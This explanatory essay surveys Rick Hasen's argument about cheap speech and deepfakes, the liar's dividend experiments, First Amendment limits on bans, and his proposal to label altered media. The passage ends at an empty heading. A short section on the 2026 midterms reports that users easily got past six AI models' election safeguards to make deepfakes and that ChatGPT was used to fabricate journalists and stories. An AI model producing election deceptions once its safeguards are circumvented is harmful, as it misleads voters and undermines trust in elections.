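# Rick Hasen on deepfakes, cheap speech and AI threats to elections

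## Who Rick Hasen is and what he means by cheap speech

Richard L. "Rick" Hasen is an American legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He studies election law, which covers who may vote, how officials count the votes, and who may spend money to influence the result. He argues that digital speech has become so cheap to make and spread that American voters now struggle to tell true from false. He has extended this argument to synthetic media, or deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. His main legal proposal is to give voters more information through labels and disclosure, and to ban very little.

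Hasen earned a law degree at UCLA in 1991 and a doctorate in political science there a year later. He clerked for a federal appeals judge and worked in private practice before teaching at Chicago-Kent, then at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles from 1998, UC Irvine from 2011 and UCLA from 2022. He directs UCLA's Safeguarding Democracy Project. In UCLA Law's *The midterm election is here. But can it go smoothly?* (2026), he and his colleague Shelby Wayment answered questions about that autumn's vote. His work on cheap speech draws on his training in both political science and law, moving from a claim about how voters learn things to one about what the Constitution allows.

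Hasen also writes the Election Law Blog, which he started on February 18, 2003. Ten years later, Hasen (2013) counted more than 40,000 posts. Many consist of a headline and a few lines from a news story, sorted by subject, and "cheap speech" is one of the subjects. On September 17, 2024, Hasen used that heading on the Election Law Blog (2024) for an Associated Press report about Elon Musk's posts after an apparent attempt on Donald Trump's life. Other scholars also post there, so Hasen doesn't choose every entry, and those he does choose don't necessarily reflect his opinion. On the blog's twentieth anniversary, he wrote on the Election Law Blog (2023) that American democracy had undergone a "slow but steady deterioration" over those years.

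### Volokh's hopeful prediction

The phrase "cheap speech" comes from Eugene Volokh, a libertarian-leaning law professor who was a year behind Hasen at UCLA's law school. *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (Volokh, 1995) starts from the cost of reaching an audience. Publishers back a work only if they expect to recover their costs, and stores have limited shelf space. So the rich find it easier to speak than the poor, and work for small or unusual audiences often never appears.

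Volokh's longest example was music. An album in 1995 cost about $8 to $15, and the musician generally received less than a tenth of that. If people could download it over what he called the "infobahn," nobody would have to press, ship or stock discs, and the price might drop to between $3 and $5. A style of music with 50,000 fans across the country, too few in any one town to interest a store, could reach all of them. He expected much the same for books, newspapers and television. Control over what people hear would pass from intermediaries, such as publishers and store owners, to speakers and listeners. Private companies would find it harder to stifle anyone, and he concluded that the First Amendment would work better than it ever had.

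Volokh did foresee drawbacks. Newspapers would lose much of their classified advertising, and people could more easily shut out subjects and viewpoints they disliked, which might weaken social cohesion. There would also be far too much material, most of it "junk." He expected critics to sort through the new music and listeners to follow the critics they liked. This approach works less well for politics, because a listener can tell within a minute or two whether she likes a song, but a voter who hears that a senator took a bribe can't tell from the claim alone whether it is true. She needs someone she trusts to have investigated it, and people have to be paid to do that work.

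Thirty years later, in *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995*, Volokh (2025) began republishing the article in installments to see what he had gotten right and wrong. Hasen had already been evaluating it for some time.

### Hasen's darker reply

In *Cheap Speech and What It Has Done (to American Democracy)*, a 2018 article, Hasen called Volokh's forecast "remarkably prescient" about the technology but far too optimistic about the politics. He acknowledged the gains in convenience, cost and variety, but argued that the same economics had weakened institutions that used to steady American democracy, above all newspapers and political parties. He developed this argument in an October 2019 lecture, published as an essay in 2020, and in the book *Cheap Speech: How Disinformation Poisons Our Politics—and How to Cure It* (2022).

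First, advertising moved from newspapers to Google and Facebook, and local investigative reporting lost the income that had paid for it. Hasen (2020) reported in *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* that journalism had shrunk by 23% between 2008 and 2017 and by 65% over two decades, a faster loss of jobs than in coal mining. About 3,000 more journalists lost their jobs or received buyout offers in the first five months of 2019. With fewer reporters watching statehouses and city halls, he expected more corruption there.

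Good reporting stayed expensive while imitating it became nearly free. Hasen told an audience at the University of Virginia that anyone can build a website that looks as good as the local newspaper's and fill it with lies (transcript in UVA Law, 2022). Volokh used "cheap" to mean that speech costs little. Hasen adds a second sense, that such speech is "often of markedly low social value" (quoted in Kosseff, *Confronting Misinformation in the Age of Cheap Speech*, 2022). He borrows from economics the idea of a "market for lemons," in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad stop paying for good ones.

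Parties weakened too. Hasen said in the same talk that thirty years ago, a politician like the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene would have had to moderate her positions to court her party's leaders. Now she can directly ask supporters on social media for $5 each, and more inflammatory appeals may bring in more money. Yasmin Dawood, a law professor at the University of Toronto, also stressed on Balkinization, a blog on constitutional law, that parties no longer screen out extreme views as much as they once did.

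In Hasen's account, the result is a "post-truth" era, in which people disagree about basic facts and no arbiter commands broad trust. Political scientists assume that voters can learn enough of the truth, through shortcuts and reliable intermediaries, to vote in line with their interests without studying policy closely. Hasen thinks that assumption is failing.

The last step is the refusal to accept defeat. By Hasen's count, Trump attacked the result of the 2020 presidential election on Twitter more than 400 times in the 19 days after the vote. Supporters organized through Facebook groups, and on January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol. Two months later, a survey found that only 26% of Republican voters thought Joe Biden had won fairly. Hasen had already drafted the book, including a warning about election violence, and had to rewrite it. He now argues that if today's polarized politics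 had existed with the technology of the 1950s, January 6 would probably not have happened.

Hasen's argument depends heavily on that counterfactual, and nobody can test it. The loss of newspaper jobs is well documented, but it is much less clear how much of the belief in a stolen election comes from cheap speech. Kosseff, who admired the book, noted Hasen's admission that the size of some of the harms is unknown, partly because platforms give researchers so little data. Hasen's 2020 essay also names two causes of the post-truth era, the decline of trusted intermediaries and the sorting of the parties into hostile camps, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. The experiments he cites there support different answers. Michael Thaler found that people over-trust news that flatters their party. Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that people tend to believe false stories they come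 across, whichever side the source is on. If Clayton's group is right, a flood of falsehood does damage by itself, whereas Thaler's result suggests that the audience's partisan bias is more to blame.

Guy Charles, another election law scholar, pressed this point in 2022, arguing that many voters are not looking for truthful political information, so better information will not reach them. In *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us*, Hasen (2022) replied that if Charles was right, the problem is much harder, and that reformers should concentrate on people in the middle who remain open to persuasion. This narrower goal is reasonable, but it limits what any of his remedies could achieve.

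### The remedies and the courts

In 2018 Hasen thought that private companies and civic groups were better placed to help than courts or government. By 2022 he was proposing more laws. He would make those who pay for online campaigning disclose who they are, and make large platforms label altered video and audio of politicians as "altered." He would outlaw false election speech, his term for lies about when, where or how people vote, such as a message telling them they can vote by text. He would tighten the ban on foreign campaign spending and stop campaigns from microtargeting, which means using detailed personal data to aim political ads at small groups. He also wants competent election administration, antitrust action against platforms that grow too powerful, and subsidies for local reporting. Because Congress may not act, he asks the public and platform employees to press the companies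 to act voluntarily.

The ban on false election speech excludes claims that an election was "rigged" or "stolen," so it would not have covered most of what Trump posted in those 19 days. Hasen accepts this limit because he fears censorship, and he wonders who would do the regulating in such a distrustful society. In *Richard L. Hasen, Cheap Speech*, a review of the book for 3:16 AM, the philosopher Walter Horn compared the whole program to handing out a couple of dozen ladles on a sinking ship.

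Most of these laws would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and the outcome often depends on the level of scrutiny judges apply. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work. Courts generally apply this test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and most such laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Judges use this test mainly for rules that apply regardless of content, such as a limit on loudspeaker noise, and for many restrictions on commercial advertising.

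Courts review campaign disclosure laws under "exacting scrutiny," a test that falls between the two. Hasen warned his UVA Law audience that the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* could endanger new disclosure rules. He also saw a risk for required labels, because making a company add a label is compelled speech. The ban on lies about voting procedure has stronger legal support, since the Court has suggested that a state may forbid speech meant to mislead voters about "voting requirements and procedures."

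Hasen thinks the Court relies too much on a "marketplace of ideas" in which truth wins by competition, and he wants the Justices to strike a different balance. Kosseff thought that change would be dangerous, and probably unnecessary for proposals as modest as Hasen's.

### Volokh, Cohen and Franks answer the book

Balkinization ran a symposium on the book in April 2022. In his contribution, *Should We Regulate Foreign Speech?*, Volokh (2022) agreed that Hasen had identified "a tremendously serious problem" and had "little quarrel" with many of his suggestions. He objected to the limits on foreigners, arguing that Americans have a right to hear what foreigners know and that the Supreme Court recognized that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that withheld "communist propaganda" sent by mail unless the addressee asked for it.

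Volokh imagined a Slovene student in Pennsylvania offering Kamala Harris's campaign evidence that Trump sexually harassed a beauty contestant. Hasen has argued that opposition research from a foreigner is a thing "of value" and therefore counts as an illegal contribution. Volokh wrote that, under that theory, it would be a crime for Harris to receive the evidence. He also doubted that an exemption for foreign news media would help, because someone would have to decide who counts as the press.

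Hasen responded by citing *Bluman v. FEC*, in which a three-judge court upheld a federal ban on political contributions and express advocacy spending (ads that urge a vote for or against a candidate) by foreign citizens other than permanent residents. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion before he joined the Supreme Court, which affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion. Hasen reads the case as holding that Americans have a compelling interest in choosing their own leaders, strong enough for the ban to survive strict scrutiny. He accused Volokh of looking for loopholes and called his attitude to foreign interference "almost blasé."

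*Bluman* supports Hasen on candidate ads but gives much less support to the broader limits he was considering. The judges expressly left open whether Congress could also stop foreigners from speaking about issues, and the Supreme Court's affirmance without opinion endorsed only the result, not their reasoning. Hasen had written that the Court might well strike down a ban on foreign ads that stir up unrest over race or immigration. His reply conceded that there are difficult cases "on the margin" but focused on foreign governments and did not resolve Volokh's example of the Slovene student.

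Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, thought Hasen's analysis did not go deep enough. In *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech*, Cohen (2022) agreed that removing bad posts after the fact does little, and praised him for examining how platforms target ads. But she argued that limits on microtargeting would miss much of the disinformation. Disinformation campaigns often spend too little to trigger disclosure rules, or use posts that are not ads, and privacy laws usually permit targeting people who have consented to it.

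Cohen sees amplification as the deeper problem. Platforms auction ad space in real time, and each auction also trains the software to give better placement to ads that provoke more reaction. Ordinary posts are ranked in a similar way, and outrage does well under both systems. Cohen wanted the companies to retrain these systems to slow material that spreads suspiciously fast, and to disclose how they work. Hasen largely agreed, but he saw little chance of such disclosure given the platforms' political strength, and suggested that it might take antitrust law to make them act.

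Mary Anne Franks, then at the University of Miami, argued in *Who Pays for Cheap Speech?* (2022) that cheap speech harms women most. She cited a 2019 report that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that all of those featured women. In her view, a law covering only fake videos of candidates treats sexual harm as less serious, although pornographic deepfakes often serve to drive women out of politics and journalism. Hasen had deliberately limited his book to elections, and in his response he called her point "a fair one."

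Franks also had doubts about labeling. She granted that it restricts less speech than a ban, but said it is also less effective, since a viewer who wants to see a woman humiliated will not mind a tag that says "altered." She did not see why companies would volunteer for reforms that cut into their profits, and she wanted Congress to narrow Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. Hasen's response discussed the harm to women at some length but did not address her doubts about labels.

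## How faked media could harm elections, and what happened in 2024 and 2026

Hasen begins his account of how synthetic media could damage an election with a genuine recording. On October 7, 2016, a month before the presidential election, the Washington Post published the "Access Hollywood" tape, a 2005 recording of Donald Trump bragging about groping women. Trump apologized. About a year later, the New York Times reported that he had told a senator and an adviser the tape was not authentic, and that he was looking for someone to find out whether the voice was his.

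In his 2019 lecture, Hasen doubted that this had persuaded anyone who followed the story. Trump apparently never made the claim in public, and even his press secretary would not back it up. But Hasen predicted that "future candidates in Trump's position will be luckier," because within a few years people without much technical skill would be able to make any politician appear to say those words. Once voters know that such fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can plausibly call it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend."

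### Used cars and news

Hasen also expected fakes to hurt honest reporting, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for lemons. Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 and a bad one, a lemon, is worth $4,000. Half the cars for sale are lemons, but only the sellers know which. A sensible buyer will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market. Lemons then make up more of the market, so buyers lower their offers and more good cars disappear.

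In Hasen's version, voters are the buyers and reputable news organizations are the owners of good cars. Voters who cannot tell real reports from convincing fakes discount everything they see and will pay less for it. Careful reporting then earns less, adding to the income newspapers had already lost. Hasen noted that dealers such as CarMax had partly solved the problem for used cars by giving buyers an intermediary with a reputation to protect. He saw no equivalent yet for political information.

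The lecture covers three harms: a voter may believe a fake recording, refuse to believe a real one, or stop trusting news of any kind. These harms can work against each other, since someone who distrusts every video is harder to fool with a fake. Hasen worried most about distrust. He followed the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who thought the main danger of online misinformation was that people would discount true information too. Hasen expected better deepfakes to make this worse, especially among the young. In a 2018 Gallup poll he cited, 33% of adults under 30 trusted the media, compared with 53% of those 65 and older.

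### Judges in information cocoons

Hasen thinks judges face the same problem as voters. Justice Antonin Scalia told an interviewer in 2013 that he read the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Times, had dropped the Washington Post because of its liberal slant, and got most of his news from talk radio. Hasen combined this example with Neal Devins and Lawrence Baum's theory that Supreme Court Justices seek the approval of the elite circles they move in. Those circles once overlapped, but now conservative Justices can look to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, while liberal Justices look to a legal profession that has moved left.

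Hasen asked his audience to imagine one Justice who constantly hears about a scourge of voter fraud from Fox News and Breitbart, and another who hears from the New York Times and MSNBC that such fraud is a myth. The two would start from different facts when considering a challenge to a restrictive voting law. Hasen saw "very little" hope of reasoned deliberation in these conditions, and his only suggestion was to choose the most open-minded judges possible.

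This part of the lecture has the least evidence behind it. An interview and a theory about social circles don't show that anyone's news habits decided a case, and deepfakes play no role, since Scalia got his news from newspapers and radio. In a published reply to the lecture, *Motivated Reasoning, Post-Truth, and Election Law*, Charles (2020) objected that judges had been dealing thoughtfully with campaign lies for decades. He cited a 1970s federal court decision that struck down New York's rules against misrepresenting an opponent. His examples show that judges can work out how much lying the First Amendment protects, but not that they can agree on how common voter fraud is, which was Hasen's concern.

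### Do voters want the truth?

Charles's larger objection was that what Hasen called a post-truth era was really partisan motivated reasoning, the habit of judging facts by whether they suit one's own party. Some of Hasen's own evidence supports this view. The lecture cites a 2016 survey in which 93% of Democrats who knew a lot about science said that human activity was the main cause of climate change, compared with 49% of those who knew little. Among Republicans, knowing more science made no difference. If lack of good information were the whole problem, well-informed Republicans should have answered more like well-informed Democrats.

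Charles's 2022 comment on the book used this point to criticize the lemons model, which assumes that buyers want a good car. Charles argued that if partisans are getting the flattering stories they want, the market hasn't failed. Hasen's book had already conceded that part of the audience seems to demand lemons. Hasen hoped that the persuadable voters he wanted to reach could support a coalition of the left and center-right committed to the rule of law, though he admitted that polarization makes such a coalition harder to build.

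Charles also wanted to separate problems that Hasen had grouped together. More information might help when a candidate lies about an opponent, but it may do little when a loser exploits real mistakes by election officials to reject the result. The remedy in that case is to run elections better. Charles wrote in 2020 that deepfakes had "not yet had an impact on our society." He and Hasen both used Nyhan's article "Why Fears of Fake News Are Overhyped," but Charles relied on a different finding, that relatively few Americans had read fake news in 2016 and that no credible evidence showed it had changed the result.

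### Testing the liar's dividend

When Hasen gave his lecture, the liar's dividend was still a hypothesis. In *The Liar's Dividend*, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants saw a real story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake, claiming either that nobody can tell what is true anymore or that opponents were behind it.

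Two of the experiments compared written reports with video of the same remarks. The table gives the change in support for the politician, compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| The politician's claim | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
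|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true anymore | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

Falsely calling a written report fake clearly helped the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim that it was fake. But Hasen's example was a video, and against video the lie worked in only one case out of four. That case came from the later experiment, when the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. This fits Hasen's forecast. However, the later experiment also took place just after the 2022 midterms, when party feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants, so the cause is uncertain.

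Politicians denied scandals long before anyone could fake a video, which is a further difficulty for the theory that the existence of fakes creates a liar's dividend. In another of the experiments, claiming that a story was fake raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with apologizing, but by only 0.06 compared with a plain denial, a difference small enough to be chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that liars today may gain little more than liars always did, but said plain denials may work better now than they used to.

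The results also complicate Charles's account. When the politician blamed opponents for a written story, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Many in the other party still disliked the politician, but less strongly. If people simply believed whatever suited their party, a claim of fakery should have raised support only on the politician's own side.

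*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment, run in early 2024, that found a dividend for video as well. The researchers showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, real footage of one of two American state legislators slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians about 4.2 on average after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that the video was manipulated.

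That gap is much larger than any in the American experiments, but it comes from a different comparison. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, and no group saw a politician who stayed silent. The researchers estimate that only about a sixth of the gap came from people doubting the video. The participants also knew little about the politicians and could never vote for them. The result makes it harder to assume that false denials don't work against video, but it doesn't show that an American candidate could have escaped the damage from the "Access Hollywood" tape by denying it was real.

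Neither team found the collapse of trust that the lemons model predicts. In the American experiments, a claim of fakery did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect either, although participants who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less. One false claim in a survey is a weak test of what years of such claims might do. Trust was also low to begin with. Among the Americans who saw no claim of fakery, 23% to 33% said they trusted the media.

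### The 2024 election

Hasen returned to AI before the 2024 election as chair of a committee of 24 scholars, former election officials and other experts. In the Safeguarding Democracy Project's *24 for ’24*, published on September 13, 2023, the members warned that AI in campaigns "raises new threats for the information environment," but they did not address the subject until their last recommendation. There they asked the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to bring AI developers and election officials together to prepare for deepfakes, floods of AI-written messages and records requests from people who don't exist, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

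None of the committee's 24 recommendations was a labeling law of the kind Hasen had proposed in 2019. The committee, which included Nyhan, wanted ideas that both parties could accept. In a statement on the day of publication, quoted by UCLA Law (2023), Hasen spoke of the "great stress" on the election system and did not mention AI. The committee asked officials to prepare for a risk but did not predict that deepfakes would decide the election.

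In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Biden still won the Democratic primary easily as a write-in candidate. In August, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph taken at a Detroit airport, although reporters had been there and other cameras had filmed the same people. His claim resembled the denial Hasen had described, but Trump was disputing evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than of his own misconduct.

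Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the fears had been overstated. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that December, they reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and they judged that the makers of the rest could have produced much the same deception cheaply without AI. So for 2024, Charles's doubts about deepfakes held up better than the more alarming forecasts. But a count of known fakes cannot show how many people dismissed something real, which was the harm that worried Hasen most.

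### The 2026 midterms

Hasen's forecast about the technology had come true by 2026. On election day, Gardner and Cleland (2026) called the midterms the first national election in which generative AI was "cheap, convincing, and carried in nearly everyone's pocket" in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that synthetic attack ads had become common enough for candidates to threaten legal action. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, received one such threat.

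AI companies' own safeguards did not prevent this. Norden and Harris (2026) reported in *The Second AI Election* that tests of six popular models showed how easily users could get around their election safeguards. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also tested whether chatbots could help voters. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious clip is real may therefore get a worthless answer, the equivalent of a worthless inspection in Hasen's used-car example.

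Ahmed also described an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Hasen's argument in his 2019 lecture suggests that this is particularly damaging, because established outlets are supposed to protect readers from lemons. That is an inference and not something he said about the operation.

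All these accounts date from before the votes were counted. They describe what people made and what the software would do, but they don't measure how many voters believed a fake or refused to believe something true.

Election officials had begun to worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about deepfakes of candidates. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June primary, people had used AI to alter publicly available footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election misinformation, including AI-supported conspiracy theories.

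Hasen's 2019 comments on deepfakes were mostly about videos of politicians, but he ended the lecture by asking whether the losers of a close election would trust the count while conspiracy theories bombarded them. He said he was "not optimistic," and that the best tools he could offer were transparency and clarity. The Los Angeles case suggests a problem with that advice, though this is again an inference. The forgers altered the same public footage that lets people check a count. Anyone can compare the altered clip with the original, but a voter who already believes the count was rigged has little reason to do so.

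## Why Hasen would label altered media and not ban it

Hasen thinks the government has a good reason to act against faked media but few lawful ways to do it. In his 2019 lecture, he called the first part of the constitutional argument "surprisingly easy to make." Voters have to weigh competing claims before they choose, so he thinks judges should accept that the government has a compelling interest in voters' access to truthful political information. But if the government decides what is true, Hasen wrote, "the cure would be worse than the disease." Trump, then president, routinely called accurate reporting "fake news," and an agency under a leader like him could declare his critics' reports false.

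### What the Supreme Court has said about lies

The Court has not always protected false political speech so strongly. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it allowed public officials to win libel suits over false statements made with "actual malice," meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Hasen thinks the Court's attitude had changed by *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez had lied at a public meeting about receiving a medal for bravery, which was a crime under the federal Stolen Valor Act.

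Six Justices voted to strike down the Act, but for different reasons. Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, refused to treat lies as a category of speech outside the First Amendment, as obscenity is. He wrote that the normal remedy is counterspeech, or answering a lie with the truth. Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny and left more room for narrow laws against lies. But he thought such laws were especially risky in politics, because prosecuting a candidate for lying could change the result of an election. Samuel Alito dissented, but he too warned that on subjects such as history and the social sciences, "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth."

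Hasen reads the three opinions together as a Court "unanimously expressing deep skepticism" of laws against campaign lies. That fairly describes their tone, but *Alvarez* was not an election case, and the Justices did not need their remarks about politics to decide it. Breyer also mentioned, without endorsing it, a Michigan decision that upheld a ban on falsely claiming to be the incumbent. Daniel Tokaji, an election law scholar then at Ohio State, saw more room for regulation than Hasen did. In *Truth, Democracy, and the Limits of Law* (2020), he argued that a narrow ban on false campaign speech might survive strict scrutiny, partly because of the harms that Hasen had documented.

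Lower courts have mostly ruled in line with Hasen's view. Daxton Stewart, a lawyer who teaches journalism at Texas Christian University, said in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* that federal appeals courts had relied on *Alvarez* to strike down state laws, some decades old, against campaign lies.

Hasen would still ban false speech about voting procedure. In a footnote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court suggested that a state may forbid messages meant to mislead voters about procedure. The Court struck down a state ban on political apparel at polling places in that case because the ban was too vague. Hasen's example of false speech is a post saying "Democrats vote on Wednesday" when the law sets the election for Tuesday, which a regulator can check without making a political judgment.

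He would also make large platforms remove such posts, though he acknowledged that *Mansky* did not address this. The case concerned polling places, where the government has more power over speech than elsewhere, so Hasen is extending the footnote when he applies it to Facebook. But his ban is narrower than the footnote in one respect. A flyer once distributed in University of Wisconsin dormitories told students to vote "at the polling place of your choice," but a vote cast at the wrong place would not count. Hasen considered the flyer misleading but not false, and doubted that a law could cover it without risking censorship. Many people would call it false, so people can disagree about what counts as a false statement even when it concerns the rules of voting.

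### How the labeling law would work

Hasen argues that regulators can check objectively whether media has been altered. An official who wanted to punish someone for calling Hillary Clinton a murderer would have to decide whether the accusation was true, but an expert can check a video of her for alterations by comparing it with the original. He therefore thought deepfakes would be "surprisingly easier to solve" than ordinary lies once the technology was ready. This kind of check works best when an original exists. When the White House press secretary shared a video in 2018 that made CNN reporter Jim Acosta look aggressive toward an intern, journalists could compare it with the broadcast footage. A scene generated entirely by software has no original.

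Hasen's truth-in-labeling law would require social media platforms and other websites with large numbers of users to use the "best reasonably available technology" to find altered video and audio and label it "altered." A regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would define that standard, taking into account the technology's cost and effectiveness. Ordinary cropping and color correction would not count as alteration. The label would apply regardless of motive, to parody as well as to smears.

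The law would not require anyone to remove altered clips, and platforms could decide for themselves whether to delete, demote or even promote them. Hasen compared the label to a Carfax report on a used car's history and presented it as a partial solution to the market for lemons. If viewers could rely on the labels, they would have more reason to trust a clip without one.

Hasen contrasted his plan with AB 730, which California passed in 2019 after a crudely altered video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk.

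| | Hasen's proposal | AB 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Large platforms and websites | Anyone who distributes the clip |
| What triggers it | Any alteration beyond minor edits | Materially deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election, shared with actual malice and intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters |
| Required label | "Altered" | "Manipulated" |
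| Satire | Labeled like everything else | Exempt |
| Remedy for the candidate | None proposed | Injunction and damages |

Hasen thought AB 730 was too vague about what counts as satire or deception. He also objected that a court could order someone to stop distributing a clip, which raises the problem of prior restraint, or stopping speech before it reaches an audience. He thought the label "manipulated" sounded like an accusation, and cited *Cook v. Gralike* (2001), in which the Supreme Court rejected ballot labels saying that candidates had disregarded voters' instructions on term limits. That comparison is weak because those labels would have appeared beside candidates' names on an official ballot, and the Court decided the case under the Constitution's rules for congressional elections, not the First Amendment.

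AB 730 was partly a labeling law too, since it allowed people to share a deceptive clip if they labeled it. The most practical difference from Hasen's proposal is who has to add the label. An anonymous or foreign forger is unlikely to label his own forgery, and Stewart pointed out that courts may never find him. A platform can label the clip no matter who posted it.

Rebecca Green, a law professor at William & Mary, argued for a ban in a Harvard Law Review essay, *Counterfeit Campaign Speech*. She argued that faking a candidate's words is a kind of fraud, closer to passing counterfeit money than to telling an ordinary lie. Her ban would cover fake images and audio of candidates made knowingly or recklessly and with intent to mislead voters. Hasen called her proposal more intrusive than his because it carried criminal penalties. Green herself doubted that the government could enforce a ban,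 since fakes are hard to trace to their makers.

### Can the government require a label?

A required label avoids censorship but raises the problem of compelled speech. Hasen answers this objection with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that clients might still owe some costs. The Court upheld the rule because it applied to commercial advertising and required only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Such a rule is valid under *Zauderer* unless it is "unjustified or unduly burdensome."

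The main obstacle is *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*), decided in 2018. California had required certain "crisis pregnancy centers," which oppose abortion, to tell clients about publicly funded family planning services that included abortion. The five more conservative Justices struck the requirement down. They said that abortion was a controversial subject and that California could have informed women itself. But they left the government free to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

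Hasen argued that the label "altered" fits within this power because it states a checkable fact, gives no opinion about why someone changed the clip, and appears on a service that a company runs for profit. He added that political posts do not change the "essentially commercial nature" of companies such as Facebook. Tokaji supported the proposal but worried that *NIFLA* signaled less tolerance for required disclosures in general. Stewart said in the First Amendment Watch interview that mandatory labels were the remedy most likely to survive in court, and compared them to the sponsorship notices on political ads. *The Right to Lie with AI?*, which he wrote with Jeremy Littau, a journalism scholar at Lehigh University, is more cautious. It found that most provisions in state deepfake laws face serious First Amendment problems, and recommended watermarking by AI companies and labeling by online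 services.

Hasen wanted similar disclosure of who pays for online campaigning. In Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a Facebook page called "Dry Alabama" appeared to be the work of Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol and supported the Republican, Roy Moore. Progressive Democrats were behind it, hoping to put off moderate Republicans. Federal law mostly requires disclosure of spending on express advocacy and on certain broadcast ads, and an online message such as "Pray for Roy Moore" is neither. Hasen would require anyone who spends above a set amount on influencing voters through social media to report the amount and the original source of the money. The rule would cover private messages sent by bots and count payments to engineers and consultants toward the total. He wanted a threshold low enough to catch the roughly $100,000 that Russia spent on Facebook ads around the 2016 election. He would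 exempt ordinary unpaid posts, journalism and people facing a real threat of harassment.

### What a missing label would mean

When Hasen gave his lecture, software could not yet detect the best deepfakes. How much his proposed law would help depends on how good the detectors become. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 political clips, of which 100 are altered, and its detector catches 80% of the altered clips and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The platform would correctly label 80 clips, wrongly label 18 genuine ones, and miss 20 altered ones. The table compares this case with one where the detector is weaker and one where altered clips are rarer.

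| Invented case | Unlabeled clips that are altered | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered clips, detector catches 80% | 20 of 902 (2.2%) | 18 of 98 (18%) |
| 100 altered clips, detector catches 30% | 70 of 952 (7.4%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| 10 altered clips, detector catches 80% | 2 of 972 (0.2%) | about 20 of 28 (71%) |

In the first case, labeling clearly helps, cutting the chance that an unlabeled clip is altered from 10% to 2.2%. With the weaker detector, the chance falls only to 7.4%. A viewer who used to be wary of every clip may now assume that an unlabeled one is genuine, and she would be wrong about 70 altered clips. A forger could make this worse by testing clips against the detector and posting only those that pass.

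Wrong labels can also increase the liar's dividend that Hasen hoped to reduce. If a detector mistakenly labels a real recording of a politician taking a bribe as altered, the politician can cite the label as evidence that the recording is fake. The last row shows that when altered clips are rare, even a fairly good detector can apply more wrong labels than right ones.

### Are platforms advertisers or editors?

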